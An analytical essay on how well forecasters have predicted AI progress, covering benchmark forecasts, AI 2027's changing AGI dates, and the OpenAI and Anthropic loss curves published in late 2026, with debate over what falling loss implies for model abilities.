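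The forecasting error on MATH is even larger when expressed as odds. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double in under a year, but the odds rose nearly 14-fold.

Minerva was a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt per problem, it scored about 34%. Chain-of-thought prompting and voting of this kind both became known only in 2022, so the forecasters were extending a trend that didn't include either technique. Neither was a large change, but together with the extra data and scale they produced about three years of expected progress.

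Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, concluded in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, his median date for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 after this result.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, three months before Google announced its Minerva model. He argued that scaling laws were only observed regularities, which could stop holding, and that the measures that improved with scale did not capture real understanding. In his view, larger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy, and the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He thought progress would require hybrid systems that combined neural networks with programs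 that explicitly manipulate symbols.

The title of Marcus's essay was wrong within months if it meant that large improvements were about to stop. It could also mean that scale alone will never make a model reliable, which nobody has disproved. Today's models still make things up, and their use of symbolic tools is a partial move toward what Marcus recommended. The essay gave no date or score that could decide between these readings.

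Later in 2022 Marcus made a more specific prediction, offering Elon Musk a bet that AI would manage at most two of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The deadline is still years away. He did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon solve many important open problems, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of such problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

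Other specific claims that progress required new ideas have also done badly. Models came to do well on the Word in Context benchmark without a new design, and reasoning models learned to recover from the errors that LeCun had expected to accumulate. Claims that lasting memory and learning on the job require new ideas have held up better so far, but their supporters rarely said how long models would lack these abilities.

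### Six ways to forecast agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares trend-based methods for predicting a model's benchmark score. Each method starts from either the model's training compute or its release date, and predicts the score directly or through one of two general measures of ability. One is Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

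To backtest the six methods, they put 38 models in order of release, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the best later ones. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

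The date did better than compute on both indirect routes, probably because it also reflects improvements in method. The test was small, though, with few leading models and some test periods of only two months.

Pimpale and colleagues used the date and Elo for their real forecasts, since both are public for nearly every leading model. They forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software), Cybench (cybersecurity contests) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores by the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about a year earlier:

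| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | Survey median | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The method assumes that Elo rises linearly over time and that scores follow an S-shaped curve as Elo rises. Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when each benchmark would reach a higher score, so the misses can be roughly converted into months. Progress was about three months behind the best-agent forecast on SWE-bench Verified and six months ahead on Cybench. It was about 17 months ahead on RE-Bench, but that forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of the models, and the 1.13 comes from only five of the seven tasks.

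Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that explanation. SWE-bench Verified is a poor test of it because scores could hardly exceed a forecast of 87% or 88%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and the models it had run, taken together, solved only 87% of the problems.

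### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

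Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still often too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

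Todd did better on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems about right. Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

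Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended scores in a straight line when he should have used something closer to odds. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

But Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Where forecasters underestimated AI, it was mostly in what models could do on tests and how much customers would pay for them.

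### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the authors' central forecast, but it was closer to their single most likely year. Because delays can be much longer than early arrivals, their medians were later. They use AGI to mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks:

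| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2025 the forecasters moved to later dates, partly because they had corrected their model and partly because progress was slower than the scenario described. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. They raised their 65% estimate to about 75% when more data came in.

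Their dates then moved earlier again. They had begun to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI that writes code well enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's August median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

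The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4%. They now expect AI to replace all human researchers at a leading company during 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

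Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable. But the November result surprised the authors, who had been somewhat reassured in August when three ways of estimating the date of an automated coder gave similar answers. The new dates also rely heavily on one assessment, and people dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

### One surprise or many?

The recent underestimates are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. A forecaster who is equally likely to be too high or too low on each of five questions has about a 3% chance of being too low on all five if the questions are independent. If all five depend entirely on whether the faster trend since 2024 continues, the chance is 50%. FrontierMath, Cybench, time horizons and revenue are closer to the second case, though they are not perfectly linked.

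Forecasts also look more balanced over a longer period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted 32 milestones six years earlier, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasters may be more consistently overconfident than they are wrong in one direction, by predicting progress too fast or too slow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On an example question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

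Accurate short-term forecasts are also weak evidence about AGI. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, as they have with FrontierMath, its scores can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

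### Current dates for AGI

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has much later dates, from a panel that it polled in April and May:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
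|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
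| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

Hassabis's standard is especially high. He has suggested testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

Legg's forecast differs from the panel's partly because his minimal AGI could fall well short of the best professionals. Lifland and colleagues use a standard about as demanding as the panel's, so definitions can't explain most of the gap between their forecasts. The panel answered before METR's assessment, but that assessment would have to move the panel's median by about 20 years to close the gap.

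The superforecasters' recent record is a reason to expect AGI sooner than 2047, the date they forecast. That date is probably far too late if forecasting AGI is like predicting a score on FrontierMath. But if AGI depends more on whether AI can do the less measurable parts of every profession, their correct forecasts about employment are a reason to give their date more weight.

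## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Most forecasts of AI have relied on test scores, partly because the leading companies rarely said how well their best models predicted text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, with an essay by Pachocki. Anthropic published the losses of its Claude models on 4 December. These releases let outsiders check how closely loss and abilities had moved together at both companies.

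### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that AI depends more than it seems to on one process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Companies use many methods to give models particular skills, but he thinks these methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from that training. If he's right, much of the rate of progress elsewhere in AI depends on how fast prediction improves, and loss is the natural measure to watch.

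According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. In 2023 OpenAI used the same kind of text to test its forecast of GPT-4's loss. Public tests are less suitable because, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains, copies of them turn up in training data, so a better score may only reflect better memorisation.

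These are some of the losses that overfeed.news and 机器之心 report. The last column follows from them:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

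These small differences in loss compound over a long text. At GPT-4's loss, a typical run of 20 correct tokens has a probability of about 1 in 80 million. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is about 1 in 4 million, which is 20 times as high.

Pachocki links a loss of 0.99 to the first ChatGPT's fluent conversation, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a loss of about 0.76 to a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He thinks a similar avalanche of basic advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that AI would contribute to them.

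The link between the loss of 0.76 and the mathematical proofs is weaker than it looks, because the models that produced the proofs had also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4. Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower the loss. Nobody has published a test that gives a pretrained model with a loss of 0.90 the post-training of 2026 and sets it the same problems, which would be needed to find out how much the better predictions mattered.

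### A sevenfold change of pace

Two days after the essay appeared, Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up was roughly four to ten times. The steeper line falls by 0.117 in the nine months to November, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier pace.

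The fit leaves out the unreleased model and uses release dates, which can come months after pretraining ends. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shares its pretraining with the OpenAI model that solved the fluid-flow problem in September. If so, the loss fell even faster than the graph shows.

How soon OpenAI reaches Pachocki's next range depends mostly on whether the new pace lasts. These dates start from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732:

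| Pace | Fall per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | September 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

A forecaster therefore needs to know why the loss started falling faster.

### Delayed fixes and more compute

gw argues that OpenAI was catching up after its two years without scaling up pretraining. Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the waiting improvements at once, and then used computing power it had not been able to use well before. Outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one more between Spud and the model behind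 GPT-6.2 Astra.

The timing fits well, and Mowshowitz also thinks pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3. A company can apply a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the pace should soon drop towards the rate in the middle row of the table.

More computing power could account for much of the fall. With Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 exponent of 0.05, cutting the loss from 0.878 to 0.761 takes about 17 times as much effective compute. If methods kept improving 2.7-fold a year, Ho and colleagues' best estimate for earlier years, they would provide about a twofold increase in nine months, and bigger training runs would have to provide the remaining eightfold or so. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from web text, and because the fall would take more compute if the loss has a minimum above zero.

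An eightfold increase is plausible for OpenAI, which had hardly scaled up pretraining since GPT-4. A 2025 comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the first one-gigawatt data-centre sites for a single AI company, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be finished in 2026. The chips were expected at about the right time for such an increase, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute each model used.

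Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can also lower its loss without very large training runs. Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that methods have improved so fast that loss reflects a model's abilities far better than training compute does. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any one training run.

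That seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most efficiency gains up to 2023 depended on growing compute. Part of the explanation may be how companies now use compute. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training text. Better text can lower the final run's loss without increasing the compute used in that run.

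Plotting the losses against training compute, as Raschka suggests, would help explain them. The 2026 models should lie on the same line as the earlier ones if OpenAI mainly bought a larger training run, and below it if OpenAI found better methods or data.

### More code, or a fault in the measurement

Toby Ord has raised two doubts about OpenAI's graph. One is that OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on this test could fall faster than their loss on other text.

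In Kaplan and colleagues' data formula, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. If doubling the code had the same effect here, it would account for nearly half of the fall in loss since February. This is a generous estimate, because the formula applies only when a shortage of data limits the model.

Ivanov offers some evidence against this explanation. He measured open models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed whichever he used. This makes it less likely that a test on code is misleading in general, but it doesn't show what OpenAI put in its training text in 2026.

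Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. A small test set makes each measured loss less certain, but every model is tested on the same tokens, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between models. A small sample is more of a problem if it isn't representative of code in general.

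A change in how OpenAI's models split text may matter more. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a list of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose the new tokens are longer, so that the same code takes 5% fewer of them (an invented figure). A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token, and the graph doesn't show a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Correcting for the longer tokens would raise the earlier pace to about 0.036 a year and reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to about fourfold.

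That would be a big correction, but it wouldn't remove the change in pace. It also wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly after February 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

### AI's part in its own development

AI systems could have helped to find better training methods. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, which is the best evidence that such help can be large. But even a threefold speed-up, the top of METR's range, would have raised OpenAI's earlier pace to only 0.066 a year, less than half the measured 0.156. If AI caused the whole change, it must have helped OpenAI's pretraining far more than it helped Anthropic's development overall. Pachocki's forecast is another reason for doubt, since he says the avalanche of pretraining advances may come in 2027.

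In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

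Weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements could both be true. If progress gets harder every year, AI could be doing much of the work while only keeping the trend steady. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about pace.

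Data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI also suggest limits. Naam reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% reliability grew from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Research involves a lot of messy work like this. A model could help greatly with some parts of it, such as running many small experiments, and still be unable to manage a whole project.

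Delayed fixes and more compute therefore seem the most likely main causes of OpenAI's faster progress. Changes in the data and the tokens seem to exaggerate it somewhat. AI assistance probably contributed too, but there is no good way to estimate how much from OpenAI's losses alone.

### The same loss, different abilities

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning.

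Ranking models by loss works even less well for GPT-4.5. Its loss of 0.876 is clearly better than o3's 0.902, but it scores 137, which is 12 points below o3 and equal to most of a year's progress at the frontier's recent pace. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

GPT-4.5 didn't have o3's reasoning training, so it does not show that loss is useless. Compared with GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 10 points higher, as Pachocki's argument would suggest. A forecaster has to know about post-training as well as loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. This rule is sensible if the developer post-trains the model competently.

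Scores and losses also sped up at different times at OpenAI:

| Period | Fall in loss | Rise in score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025) | 0.002 | 22.0 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.141 | 27.4 | 17 |

Almost all of the improvement in prediction came in the second period, but the score rose more slowly then. Someone who knew only the losses would have expected it to rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. According to 机器之心, METR found no corresponding jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index when loss fell faster in 2026.

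A point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down, so these rates aren't perfectly comparable. Some of the benefit of better pretraining may also not have appeared yet, because a company needs time to work out the best reinforcement learning for a new model.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures include three models that it has not released. The losses and scores below are those that 机器之心 gives. It puts the launch of Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic announced the model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table uses the later date:

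| Model | Date | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
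| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss predicted scores much better within 2026. The seven models from that year rank in the same order by loss and by score, except that Opus 5.5 outscores the unreleased August model. The correlation between loss and score is −0.95. However, the later models probably benefited from better post-training as well as better pretraining, so the table can't show how much of the rise in scores came from lower loss.

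Anthropic's announced models hardly support 机器之心's description of the company's loss as dropping sharply in 2026. Their loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by 0.022 a year from then to the announcement of Fable 5.2 in November. The second figure would be 0.031 if Fable 5.2 had launched in September. It rises to 0.043 with the unreleased November model as the end point, but that comparison exaggerates the change because outsiders would normally not see such a model until months later.

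A roughly steady loss fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's scores rise faster from late 2025. AI could still have contributed by improving the reinforcement learning.

### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because each company tests its models on its own private code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. A file full of standard settings, for example, is easier to predict than a new algorithm.

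The companies also use different tokens. Suppose two models predict the same piece of code equally well, so that each model's negative log probabilities add up to 240. If one model splits the code into 300 tokens and the other into 250 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.96.

Faisal reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, and even comparing shapes takes care. A fall of 0.01 is about 4% of Fable 5.2's loss but only 1.3% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Percentages can also mislead, because nobody knows how much of either loss is unavoidable. If a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 0.15 on Anthropic's code, the fall from 0.250 to 0.225 removed a quarter of the avoidable loss, though only a tenth of the total.

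The companies could solve most of this by testing their models on the same private text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. An outside evaluator would need to hold the text, so that neither company could train on it. Comparing the capability scores also requires care, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

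### Progress at a fixed loss

Open models make a fairer comparison possible, because anyone can run them on the same text. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model, adjusted it for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}.$$

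The constant *c*, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

This is the best available estimate of how much the loss leaves out, but it is based on few models. Newer models usually have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effect of loss from that of date. The date also reflects everything else that changed, including better reinforcement learning, longer thinking and training aimed at particular benchmarks. Results for individual companies varied more, though 52% was still within their margins of error.

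Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points also depends on the period. Every model in the study was already a reasoning model. When OpenAI and Anthropic first introduced reasoning, progress at a fixed loss was much faster, at about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and 16 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. The figure may be a reasonable guide to the steady improvement of an existing method, but it would be a poor one for a year in which someone found another breakthrough in post-training.

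A limit on loss would make past data less useful for a different reason. A forecaster could no longer assume that a model with a given loss had the abilities that used to go with it. By Ivanov's figures, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. But Kaplan expects developers to respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan also warns that developers could make the measured loss worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training.

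Loss may be most informative about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives evidence that these abilities improve consistently as the pretrained model's loss falls. That makes sense, because loss measures how well a model predicts each token without reasoning first. OpenAI has published the relation between its models' losses and the length of task they can do without written reasoning, which is closer to a usable forecast than a link between loss and abilities in general.

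### Did anyone predict the abilities?

Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and this seems true of the published record. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but from compute rather than loss, and only on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. Nobody is known to have predicted that a model with a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would produce new mathematics.

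The objection is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't make forecasts about a scale they had never seen. But it does apply to OpenAI, whose researchers had the losses and every model's test scores for years and could have published predictions for the next model.

Although loss doesn't reliably predict particular abilities, Ivanov's formula and Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that it can help predict a model's average score over many tests, at least while post-training changes steadily. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the next model will be better overall.

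Predicting an average score is not enough for someone worried about one particular ability, such as designing a weapon or automating AI research. The average can rise by the expected amount while that ability improves far more than the rest. Yudkowsky's objection is strong here, and a more accurate loss curve wouldn't answer it.

Pachocki made his prediction for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "transformative" could describe almost any impressive result. OpenAI could set a better test by specifying the task, score, loss and amount of reinforcement learning before it trains the model. For example, it could predict how often a model with a loss of 0.70 will design an evaluation that METR's staff find useful, which none of the models in METR's November tests did.
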